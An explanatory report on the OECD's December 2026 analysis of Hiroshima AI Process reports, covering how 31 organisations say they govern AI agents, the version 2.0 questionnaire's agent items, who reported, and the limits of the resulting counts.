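# How organisations say they govern AI agents: the OECD's December 2026 findings from Hiroshima AI Process reports

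## What did the OECD publish, and where did it come from?

On 1 December 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, published *Governing agentic AI*, a short analysis of how organisations say they govern AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The analysis is a blog post by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website. It is based on 31 reports, each of which is one organisation's completed questionnaire about how it manages the risks of AI. The OECD publishes each report under the organisation's name. The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on advanced AI that the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began in 2023. Taking part is voluntary.

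Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 (84%) build or deploy AI agents. Russo and Choi found that the scale varies from a few agents used for in-house research to thousands of product releases with agentic features, but each organisation counts once. The uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces. The rest of the post covers what the 26 organisations report about assessing the risks of their agents and keeping them under control.

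According to a disclaimer above the text, which also appears on other posts on the site, the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD on AI) or their member countries. Ambassadors of the OECD's member countries sit on its Council, which defines and oversees the organisation's work, according to its *Members and partners* page. Some OECD texts carry the agreement of governments. The best known in this field is the 2019 Recommendation on AI, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The December post does not carry that agreement. Anyone can check its counts against the public documents they come from, but its two authors decided what to count.

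The OECD is a policy forum that also collects data. It cannot fine companies or order them to change their products, and the post does not bind the organisations it covers.

### AI agents and agentic AI

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never came. A chatbot that only answers will explain the refund rules, and the customer must then apply for the refund. An agent can look up the order in the shop's database, check the courier's tracking record and instruct the payment system to return the money. These are its tools, meaning software an agent can call to act. An agent that gets the rules wrong will already have moved the money, whereas a chatbot would only have given the customer bad information.

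The OECD's definition, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, is more abstract but means much the same. It defines AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy". They use tools as needed to reach particular goals, and they adapt as inputs and circumstances change. "Agentic AI" is a narrower term. It generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and work together towards a complex objective over a long period, with little human supervision. In the shop, that might be one agent that reads complaints, a second that looks for fraud and a third that makes payments, all running day and night.

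Both definitions come from a longer OECD paper of February 2026, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto. They worked from existing definitions and found that people in the field used the two terms interchangeably. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, they reviewed 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input.

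Aranda and Sugimoto also separate autonomy from agency. A thermostat acts without anyone's help, so it has some autonomy, but it cannot reason about its goals. They set out four levels of autonomy in action. In the refund case, a system at the lowest level recommends a refund and a member of staff decides whether to make one. At the second level, the system proposes to make the payment itself but waits for approval. At the third, it pays unless somebody stops it, and at the fourth, it pays with no human involvement. The count of 26 alone does not distinguish between these levels, and it would include an organisation whose agents wait for approval at every step.

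The count also doesn't show how many organisations run agentic AI in the strict sense. Russo and Choi use "agentic AI" in their title, but they count any organisation that builds or deploys even one AI agent.

### The Hiroshima AI Process and its Code of Conduct

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, when generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) had become a pressing matter for governments. Its main product for companies, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, followed within six months. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, the leaders welcomed the Code and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying it.

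The Code is voluntary guidance, and the G7 presented it as something for organisations to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules. It consists of 11 actions, here in shortened form:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the life of a system, before and after release.
2. Once a system is in use, find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Tell the public what a system can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it.
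4. Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
5. Draw up, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including physical security and protection against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, give users a way to recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarks.
8. Put research on societal, safety and security risks first, along with investment in ways to reduce them.
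9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's largest problems, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The word "agent" does not appear in the Code, but some of the risks listed under the first action fit agents well. One is the effect of "system interaction and tool use", such as controlling physical systems or interfering with critical infrastructure. Another is that models might copy themselves or train other models. An organisation that took the first action seriously in 2023 would already have had reason to look at what its systems could do as well as what they could say. But the G7 left the detail open, and organisations were to act in proportion to their own judgement of the risk.

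### How the OECD came to monitor it

In the Code itself, the G7 committed to developing proposals for monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others. Italy's G7 presidency took on the work the following year. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), known as the Trento Declaration, ministers undertook on 15 March to develop ways of monitoring how organisations that had voluntarily committed to the Code were applying it, with the OECD's support. They wanted accountability and also wanted to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct", a much more ambitious aim than collecting descriptions of company policy.

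The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to the Italian presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, research bodies and firms that audit AI for others.

The finished version opened on 7 February 2025 as the HAIP Reporting Framework. The OECD (2025) announced that 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already pledged to complete it, and set 15 April as the date for the first reports. "Monitoring" here means only that the organisations describe their own practice and the OECD publishes and analyses the descriptions.

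The questionnaire does not go through the 11 actions one at a time. The OECD grouped them into seven themes, and version 2.0 has kept the grouping. The form for version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, shows which actions stand behind each theme:

| Theme of the questionnaire | Actions of the Code, as matched in version 1 |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
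| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 |

Provenance, in the fifth theme, means a record of where a piece of content came from. No theme is specifically about agents, and no question in version 1 mentioned them, so the 2025 reports contain no earlier count to compare with the 26 of 31.

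### Twenty reports or twenty-five

The OECD published the first 19 reports on 22 April 2025, and its *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations by name. The official study of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), followed in September and analysed submissions from 20 organisations.

The OECD gives a different number elsewhere. On its framework page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it says that the first round produced 25 reports and that the September study analyses them. It says the same in a November 2026 post, *Inside AI risk management*.

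The two figures belong to different dates. Organisations could go on submitting after the first deadline, and some did. A list of the 2025 submissions that Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, compiled for the Brookings Institution includes Abeja, Amazon and Hitachi, none of which was among the first 19. By the end of the year the total had reached 25. It was still 25 on 4 May 2026, by the count in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group. The study's own abstract gives 20, and that is the number to use for its findings. The other five reports most likely arrived too late for it. (The 20 organisations of the 2024 pilot are a separate count again.)

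### Version 2.0

According to the OECD's summary of the study, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the first participants wanted a simpler form with clearer guidance, and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation. The definition of advanced AI covered both the developers of the largest models and small teams working on regional language models, which sometimes made their reports hard to compare. Participants also suggested updating the questions every year to cover new risks, and gave agents as one example.

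Version 2.0 addresses most of this. The OECD tested it with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under France's presidency. The new form distinguishes three roles so that each organisation can concentrate on the questions that concern it (OECD, 2026). In the online shop example, the model developer is the company that trained the underlying language model, the application developer is the firm that turned the model into a customer-service product, and the deployer is the shop that uses the product. One organisation may fill more than one role.

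Two other changes directly affect the December figures. The questionnaire now covers agents, and several questions combine tick-box answers, which are easy to count, with free-text answers. Version 1 consisted almost entirely of open questions, so anyone who wanted a number had to read the written answers and decide which ones qualified.

The new version also covers a wider range of organisations. The Code addresses those that develop the most advanced systems, while Version 2.0 reaches "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers" (OECD, 2026), with particular attention to small and medium-sized firms. The phrase "build or deploy" in the December count reflects this wider scope, so the 26 can include a business that has never trained a model and only uses agents it bought. Because of this change, differences between the 25 reports from 2025 and the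 31 from 2026 may come from who answered as much as from any change in practice.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the launch. The two blog posts draw on 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026.

### The series of posts

Russo and Choi's post is the second in a series. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Russo and Choi published the first, which repeated the figure of 25, on 23 November 2026. It covers who is reporting and how they manage AI risk in general. In it, the three promised closer studies of particular findings, beginning with agents, and the December post followed eight days later. Russo and Choi present the December post as a complement to another OECD publication, *Agentic AI in Organisations*, which is based on interviews with practitioners instead of questionnaires.

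Both posts have "early" in their titles, and a full analytical report is to follow. In May the OECD asked for submissions by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, but by November the deadline was 15 January 2027. Organisations that missed the first count can therefore still add their reports, and the figure of 26 out of 31 may change before the full analysis appears.

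## What does the questionnaire ask about AI agents?

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions and 43 lettered follow-ups. Ten of these 74 items concern agents, but only question 14 asks every organisation whether it has agents.

### How the form works

An organisation first ticks its role: model developer, application developer, deployer or "other". It can tick more than one, and it may also give its size, from micro (fewer than 10 employees) to large (250 or more). Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions for all three named roles. It recommends question 18, about the sources of training data, for model developers, and question 26, about telling people they are dealing with AI, for application developers and deployers. Organisations may also answer questions recommended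 for other roles if they are relevant.

Organisations answer some questions by choosing one option, usually "yes", "no" or "not applicable". For others, they tick all the practices that apply from a list. The rest take free-text answers. Many questions also have a "tools used" or "metrics used" field, where organisations can name products from an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI or suggest additions to it.

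Rendtorff-Smith, Russo and Choi explained in their November post for the OECD that where a question combines tick boxes with text, the ticks show how many organisations report a practice and the text shows how they carry it out. Question 21, for example, has boxes for the bodies that oversee AI risk, from the board of directors down, and a follow-up that asks which of them make decisions and which only give advice.

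Organisations must answer the items marked with an asterisk. Two of the ten items on agents have no asterisk in the current form, whereas the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required participants to answer every question. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, also from the pilot, estimates that the whole questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is not long for a company with thousands of products, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

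### What version 1 asked

Only one of the 39 questions in version 1 called for a yes or no answer, on whether the organisation used incident reports to help identify risks. Some of the open questions combined several questions. For example, one covered risk metrics and their caveats, who could report vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who did.

None of the 39 questions in version 1 mentioned agents, but eight of the ten new items on agents developed from them. For example, the OECD asked in version 1 how users could know that they were interacting with an advanced AI system. Question 26 keeps that wording almost unchanged and adds a list of boxes, one of which is about systems that act on the user's behalf. The old question about "any other methods" of transparency is now question 19, which has a follow-up that mentions agents. The two items with no earlier version are question 14 and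 its follow-up, 14.A, which asks what controls an organisation places on its agents.

The questionnaire's open form produced reports that were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of them, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, another ten combined these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Several organisations marked questions "not applicable".

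Some answers also gave very little detail. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on how the company classifies risks is one sentence directing the reader to a section of Anthropic's website. Most of its other answers do the same. The report does not mention agents, but the OECD had not asked about them, so the omission does not show whether Anthropic had anything to say on the subject.

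Organisations can still answer version 2.0 with links, and some items ask for them. But when they tick a box, the answer appears in the report itself, worded the same for every organisation.

### The ten items on agents

| Item | What it covers | Type of answer | Must answer? | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Thresholds for severe risk, with agentic AI as an optional topic | Free text | Yes | All three roles |
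| 2 | Ways of identifying risks from agents, and from agents interacting | Tick-boxes, with space for details | Yes | All three roles |
| 7A | Risk management across a system's life, with agentic AI treated separately "where relevant" | Free text | Yes | All three roles |
| 11.A | Threat modelling, with "agentic security" as an example | Tick-box | Yes | All three roles |
| 13 | Monitoring and emergency controls for agents | Tick-box | No | All three roles |
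| 14 | Whether the organisation develops or deploys agentic AI | Single choice | Yes | All three roles |
| 14.A | Categories of control on agents | Tick-boxes | Yes, after a "yes" to 14 | All three roles |
| 15.A | Whether public documents cover the monitoring of interactions between agents | Tick-box | Yes, after a "yes" to 15 | All three roles |
| 19.A | Other transparency measures, including any for agents | Free text | No | Model and application developers |
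| 26 | Telling users when a system acts on their behalf | Tick-box | Yes | Application developers and deployers |

Eight of the ten questions carry an asterisk, but an organisation can complete six of those eight without mentioning agents, by ticking other boxes in the list or writing about something else. Only question 14 requires every organisation to address agents, and only 14.A requires those that answer "yes" to say more.

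**Thresholds and risk identification.** Item 1A asks how an organisation decides that a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless it took adequate measures against it. The threshold may be a capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, or a degree of harm. Agents come last in a list of things the organisation "may also describe". One box in Question 1 covers safety measures for dangerous capabilities, including "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". The box also covers chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and cyberattacks, so a tick does not show that an organisation has set a threshold for autonomy.

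Question 2 is more direct, with two of its 18 boxes about agents. The first is for specific methods of identifying risks from agentic capabilities, such as taking actions, using tools and planning in several steps, and has space for the organisation to describe its methods. The second is for risks that arise when several agents interact. In the online shop, for example, an agent that reads complaints might pass a false claim to the agent that makes payments, which then treats the claim as already checked. An organisation that ticks this box gets a further question about how it monitors such interactions or assesses the risk.

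Question 2 has no box for "none of these". An empty box could mean that the organisation has no agents, that it has agents but does not follow the practice, or that whoever filled in the form missed the box. A "yes" to question 14 rules out the first explanation but leaves the other two.

**Risk management and security.** Item 7A asks organisations to describe their whole approach to managing risk, from design to daily operation. The answer should cover how their practices fit together, how problems reach senior staff, how often they review their methods and what prompts a review. "Where relevant", it should also distinguish between types of AI, with generative and agentic AI given as examples. Because one answer has to cover so much, an organisation could easily leave agents out even if it manages them carefully.

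The relevant box in item 11.A is for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how somebody might attack a system. The examples given are data poisoning (tampering with training data), prompt injection (planting instructions in material the system will read) and "agentic security". A company that has studied only data poisoning can honestly tick the box, so the number of ticks cannot show how many organisations have considered attacks on agents.

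**Agents in operation.** The box in question 13 covers monitoring and emergency controls "specific to agentic AI systems". The examples are the ability to interrupt a series of actions, override an agent's permission to use tools, or take back authority given to it. Question 13 has no asterisk, so a missing tick may only mean that the organisation skipped the question. Because the box combines monitoring with emergency controls, a company that watches its agents closely but has no quick way to stop them would have to decide for itself whether to tick it.

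Item 14.A covers some of the same controls but lists monitoring separately from the power to interrupt. It has boxes for four categories of control: limits on the agent's action space (the actions it is technically able to take), human oversight or interruptibility, monitoring, and logging of what the agent does. It also has boxes for "other" and "not currently implemented". No other tick-list in the table lets an organisation report that it has nothing in place. Few organisations are likely to tick "not currently implemented", since the OECD publishes the answers under their names.

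Item 15.A asks what an organisation's public documentation includes, and one of the options is "Monitoring agent to agent interactions". The question covers documentation for "any" of the organisation's AI products, so it can tick the box even if only one product's documentation includes this. Item 19.A, which is optional, asks organisations to describe other transparency measures, including any that relate to agents.

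Question 26 includes a box for telling users when a system acts autonomously or carries out actions for them, though it does not use the word "agent". The examples given are buying things, sending messages and changing files. The OECD recommends the question to deployers, but its wording refers to an AI system "developed by your organization". A shop that bought its refund agent from another company might reasonably conclude that the question does not apply to it.

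Other parts of the form are relevant to agents but don't mention them. Question 8, on security during testing, has boxes for restricting internet access, switching off or simulating high-impact capabilities, and keeping riskier tests under human control. These precautions are especially important for systems that can take actions, but a developer can tick the boxes based on tests of an ordinary chatbot.

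### How wide is question 14?

Question 14 asks whether the organisation develops or deploys agentic AI systems, described in brackets as "systems that can autonomously plan/act or use tools". An endnote repeats the OECD's formal definitions from *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The description in brackets is broader than the OECD's definition of agentic AI because it does not require several agents, a long period or a complex objective.

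For example, a shop with one refund agent should answer "yes" by the wording in brackets, because the agent plans, acts and uses tools. But a strict reader of the endnote would answer "no", because the shop has an AI agent but not agentic AI.

The wording may cover even simpler systems. Suppose the shop has only a chatbot that searches the help pages before it replies. The search engine is a tool. If "autonomously" applies only to planning and acting, any system that uses tools counts and the shop should answer "yes". If it also applies to using tools, the answer depends on whether the chatbot decides for itself when to search. Two shops with the same chatbot could therefore give different answers in good faith.

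The figure of 26 almost certainly comes from this question, since no other item covers whether an organisation has agents. If respondents followed the words in brackets, the 26 organisations each have at least one system that can act or use tools with some autonomy. That fits Russo and Choi's description in their post for the OECD. The figure may be slightly high, because it could include a few organisations that only have chatbots with a search function. The number with agentic AI as defined in the endnote could be much smaller.

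The count could also be too low, because an organisation that runs a single agent might have read the endnote and answered "no". This could apply to at most five of the 31 organisations, as the rest are already counted. Overcounting seems more likely, because the narrow definition is in the endnote, while the question itself uses the broad wording.

The wording "develop or deploy" also covers firms that only use agents they bought. The roles ticked at the start of the form help a little to identify these firms, since an organisation that ticked only "deployer" and answered "yes" is presumably one of them. But many organisations have several roles, and their answers do not show which role involves agents.

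A broad question makes some sense for a first survey because it brings in organisations that might otherwise say nothing about their controls, but it is less useful for telling systems apart. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that future classifications could distinguish systems by their level of autonomy, how far they adapt, where they operate and how large their effects are, but Question 14 covers none of these.

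### Two shops that tick the same box

The human oversight box in item 14.A covers approval requirements for sensitive actions, ways to pass a case to a person, and ways to interrupt the agent. Two hypothetical shops, Firm A and Firm B, each have an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them for more than £500. At Firm A, an employee approves every refund. At Firm B, the agent pays refunds of up to £500 by itself, and an employee approves the other 20.

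Both firms correctly tick the box, so they would be identical in the OECD's count, although people check 1,000 payments a day at Firm A and 20 at Firm B. Suppose the agents misread the refund rules and each wrongly grants 30 small refunds a day. Firm A's employee has a chance to stop each one, but nobody at Firm B sees them before the money goes out.

This does not prove that Firm A has better oversight. If one person approves every payment in an eight-hour day, they have less than 30 seconds for each and may click "approve" out of habit. Firm B's employee has 24 minutes for each large refund, which is enough to read the file and ring the customer. A third firm, where nobody approves anything but staff can switch the agent off, could tick the same box.

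To compare the firms, a reader would need to know which payments go to a person, what that person sees, how long each check takes and how often the person refuses. It would also help to know whether the agent waits or goes ahead if nobody responds. These details need a written answer, but item 14.A has no space to describe the controls an organisation has ticked. "Other" is for controls that are not on the list, and the tools field is for product names. In the Word copy of the form, which organisations can use to prepare their answers, even the general comments box for this part comes before question 14.

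The two firms could describe how they handle refunds under item 7A, as part of their general account of risk management. Firm A might write that an employee approves every refund, and Firm B that its agent pays small refunds without approval. But if Firm B wrote only about testing and staff training, a reader would learn nothing about the limit on its agent's refunds. The OECD's count of organisations that describe a practice in free text is therefore a minimum, because others may follow the practice without mentioning it.

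Firm B may also have a good reason to withhold details such as its £500 limit. The OECD told organisations in the pilot to leave out confidential and proprietary data, and a dishonest customer who knew about the limit could claim £499. Firm B could still report that its staff check 2% of refunds before payment, and a reader would learn far more from that than from the tick.

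## Which organisations reported, and which did not?

The OECD published all 31 reports on 2 October 2026. Nine came from France, more than from any other country, and 27 came from G7 members. The OECD's public list also includes the 25 reports from 2025, so readers can compare the two years.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports on 2 October 2026 | Organisations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
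| Japan | 9 | 7 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
| United States | 7 | 6 | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Google (almost certainly), Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | Data Privacy and AI |
| India | 1 | 1 | Infosys |
| Korea | 1 | 1 | Fayston Preparatory School |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | MGOIT |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | Criteo |
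| Denmark and Israel | 1 each | 0 | None |

The sixth US entry is unnamed, but it is almost certainly Google's. One US entry from 2025 is also unnamed, and its date, 18 April, matches that of Google's first report. The OECD's list of pledges from May 2026 has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear alphabetically.

The mix of countries probably depends a good deal on which governments promoted the questionnaire at home. France went from no reports to nine in the year that it held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan, where the process began, had the most reports in 2025. No British or Italian organisation reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

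### From OpenAI to a preparatory school

At least 15 of the 31 organisations are large, with 250 or more employees, although version 2.0 was meant to attract smaller ones. Bogen and colleagues recorded the size of 15 of the 31 when they reported in 2025. Twelve were large, one was medium-sized and two were micro-enterprises. Infosys, OpenText and RATP are also large.

The organisations that reported do very different kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models and sell products built on them, so each fills at least two of the three roles in the questionnaire. Jus Mundi offers a legal research service, which makes it mainly an application developer. RATP runs the Paris metro and is probably mainly a deployer. Fayston Preparatory School, in Korea, has reported in both years, and its 2025 report was 14 pages long, four more than Anthropic's.

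A school can take part because the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" broadly enough to include a spam filter. According to Bogen and colleagues, the definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Russo and Choi describe the respondents as organisations "developing and using the most advanced AI systems". That description fits OpenAI much better than it fits some of the other respondents.

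The use of agents varies just as widely, from a few research agents to features in thousands of product releases. Russo and Choi do not name the organisations at either end of this range, but the 26 with agents include at least one micro-enterprise.

### What became of the pledges

At the launch in May, the OECD named the organisations that had promised to complete the new questionnaire, 56 in all counting Google. By 30 November, 21 of them had a version 2.0 report on the public list. The 35 that did not included Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Zalando. H Company, a Paris start-up, was also missing, and its answers would have been especially useful because it specialises in AI agents.

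Organisations that had reported before were much more likely to keep their promise:

| | Pledged in May | Reported by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Had reported in 2025 | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Had not reported before | 40 | 10 (25%) |

Companies that reported in 2025 have an advantage over newcomers because they can adapt their old answers and have staff who know the process. Some newcomers may also have pledged because the launch was a good occasion, without deciding who would write the report. None of the 35 has necessarily broken its pledge, since the OECD only encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September and accepts reports at any time.

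The other ten of the 31 reported without appearing on the pledge list. Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Hitachi, MGOIT and NTT had all reported in 2025. EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, League and Ubie were new.

Sixteen of the 31 organisations had also reported in 2025. Nine organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November: Abeja, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. In the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD required a new report at least every 12 months and said it might delist organisations that fell behind. It now only invites organisations to update their reports annually, and the nine old reports are still on its site.

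### Large developers that are missing

Apple, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not report in 2025 or 2026, and none of them pledged to. The absence of Meta and Nvidia matters because other companies can download models they have released and use them to build agents. Amazon reported in 2025, and Mistral AI has at least pledged to report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all took part, so the sample covers several of the leading American developers, but not all of them.

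According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation can take part only if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. They found that this rule shut out organisations from 13 of the 57 countries in the HAIP Friends Group, whose governments support the process. The 13 include Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, all of which have significant AI development. For three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, the position is unclear because the European Union adheres to the Recommendation as a body. No Chinese company has reported. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI, so its developers are probably ineligible.

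Apple, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are all American, so the rule does not explain why they are missing. Companies of that size probably knew about the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the first version later submitted a report.

For smaller firms, a more plausible reason for not reporting is that they knew little about the framework. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people working in AI, and about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Some specialised companies thought it was meant for developers of large models. Others could not easily answer questions about training data or testing because their suppliers held the information. A shop that buys its refund agent from another firm would have the same problem.

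The time needed to fill in the form should be less of an obstacle, since the OECD estimates that it takes only a few hours. But an organisation must also confirm that it has all the necessary internal authorisations and accept responsibility for anything it discloses. In a large company, legal approval could easily take longer than filling in the form.

### Why organisations volunteer

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants in 2025, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's website, they explain that a company's reasons depended on whom it was writing for. They found five audiences:

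- International bodies, such as the OECD and the G7, among whom companies wanted to be visible.
- Governments and regulators, whose trust they hoped to gain and whose rules they hoped to influence.
- Business customers and partners, who wanted to know who is accountable for which risks.
- The general public, including students looking for jobs, to whom a company could present itself as ethical.
- Their own employees, who needed a shared understanding of the company's AI policies.

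Many of the companies valued preparing a report as much as the published result, because it made departments agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. On its *Reporting Framework* page, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites similar benefits as evidence of the framework's value.

Two companies in the 2026 sample have publicly explained why they reported, and both have a commercial interest. One is Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets businesses run AI agents. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, written for the OECD's website, Salesforce complains that a multinational customer must prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction, even when the agent and its safeguards are the same everywhere. It would like a single public report to count in every jurisdiction.

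OpenText (2026), a Canadian data-management company, announced that it had joined the framework on 29 May, the day after the launch. In its press release, the company presented taking part as a natural extension of its work on trust in AI and mentioned its 120,000 business and government customers. The OECD published OpenText's report four months later, so the company got publicity for joining before the public could read its answers.

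Concern for their reputation also gives organisations a reason to be wary of comparison. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would discourage some organisations from reporting and encourage the rest to write for the score. If they were right, a stricter exercise would produce better evidence but cover fewer organisations.

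### How volunteering may shape the sample

The reported rates of risk assessment and control are probably higher than the true rates among all organisations that use agents, because organisations with good controls have more reason to report. A company that limits what its customer-service agent can do, logs the agent's actions and has staff who can stop it can fill in the questionnaire and show the result to customers. If it had done none of this, it would have to publish its failings under its own name or answer dishonestly, and it could avoid both by not reporting.

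Some participants also have a professional interest in AI governance. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy and micro-enterprise, used its 2025 report to outline how it advises clients. Bogen and colleagues found that some small developers used their reports to advertise their compliance expertise. Such firms are more likely than most to have written policies, regardless of what they do with agents in practice.

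Selection does not raise every figure. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and relied on links to documents published elsewhere, so a count based on written answers could understate what the largest developers do. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that reporting may prompt organisations with less mature processes to improve them. If so, some participants may have joined because their governance was weak.

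Nobody can correct for these effects by calculation. In an ordinary survey, researchers draw a sample from a known population, so they can estimate how far chance might have moved the result. Here the organisations chose whether to report, and nobody has a list of all those that could have. The finding that 84% have agents applies only to these 31 organisations, not to companies in general. The reports are more useful for questions about particular organisations, such as what OpenAI and Anthropic each disclose about their agents.

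### Reports after the first count

The OECD added four more version 2.0 reports in November, which brought the total to 35. They came from Odysai in France (2 November), Cognisant in Japan and Suhul in the United States (both 10 November), and By My Side Labs in Korea (19 November). None of these organisations had pledged in May or reported in 2025, and the two blog posts do not cover their reports. Depending on how they answered question 14, the share of organisations with agents would now be between 74% and 86%.

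More reports will probably follow, because the OECD has moved the deadline for its full analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. Some reports also came late in the first round. Five of the 25 reports from 2025 appeared in the last three months of that year, including Amazon's on 31 October and one from Infosys on 29 December. The 35 organisations with outstanding pledges, including Amazon and Mistral AI, still have time to be included in the analysis.

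Organisations that report after October can read the first 31 reports before writing their own. The OECD wants them to learn from one another. Some may adopt a control because they saw it in another company's report, while others may only borrow the wording. If the full analysis finds more organisations reporting controls on their agents than the December post did, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from better practice.

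## How do organisations say they assess the risks of agents?

Of the 26 organisations with agents, 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents' capabilities, according to Russo and Choi's post for the OECD. Sixteen (62%) describe how their risk management covers agents throughout a system's life, from design to daily operation. Only eight (31%) describe system-level risk assessments, which cover an agent's tools, data, memory, connections and workflow as well as its model.

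The first figure is almost certainly a count of ticks in question 2, since the wording is nearly the same. The other two are probably minimums taken from written answers, because the form has no box for either practice.

At least ten of the 26 organisations must be among both the 20 and the 16, and at most six can have reported neither practice. The gap between the 20 and the eight matters more. At least 12 organisations report practices specific to agents without describing a system-level assessment. Some of them may test whether a model can plan several steps ahead or use a tool without supervision. That test is sensible and would justify ticking the box, but it would not show them what the agent might do with access to a real payment system.

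### What a test of the model covers

The online shop's refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. At its centre is a language model, which the shop most likely rents from a developer. To test the model by itself, an assessor gives it sample messages and scores the responses. For this job, the assessor could check whether the model:

- understands complaints that are badly spelt, angry or in another language
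- applies the refund rules correctly to sample cases
- invents order numbers or policies
- keeps to its instructions when a customer tries to argue it out of them
- chooses the right tool and gives it the right order number and amount

A model that does badly on these tests is not fit for the job. But a language model only produces output such as text, and money moves only when other software finds a refund request in that text and passes it to the payment system. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University, calls this surrounding software the "harness". It supplies the model with information, carries out its requests to use tools, stores its memory and handles approvals and interruptions. Liu argues that evaluations of an agent should cover the model and the harness together. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, has also issued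 guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

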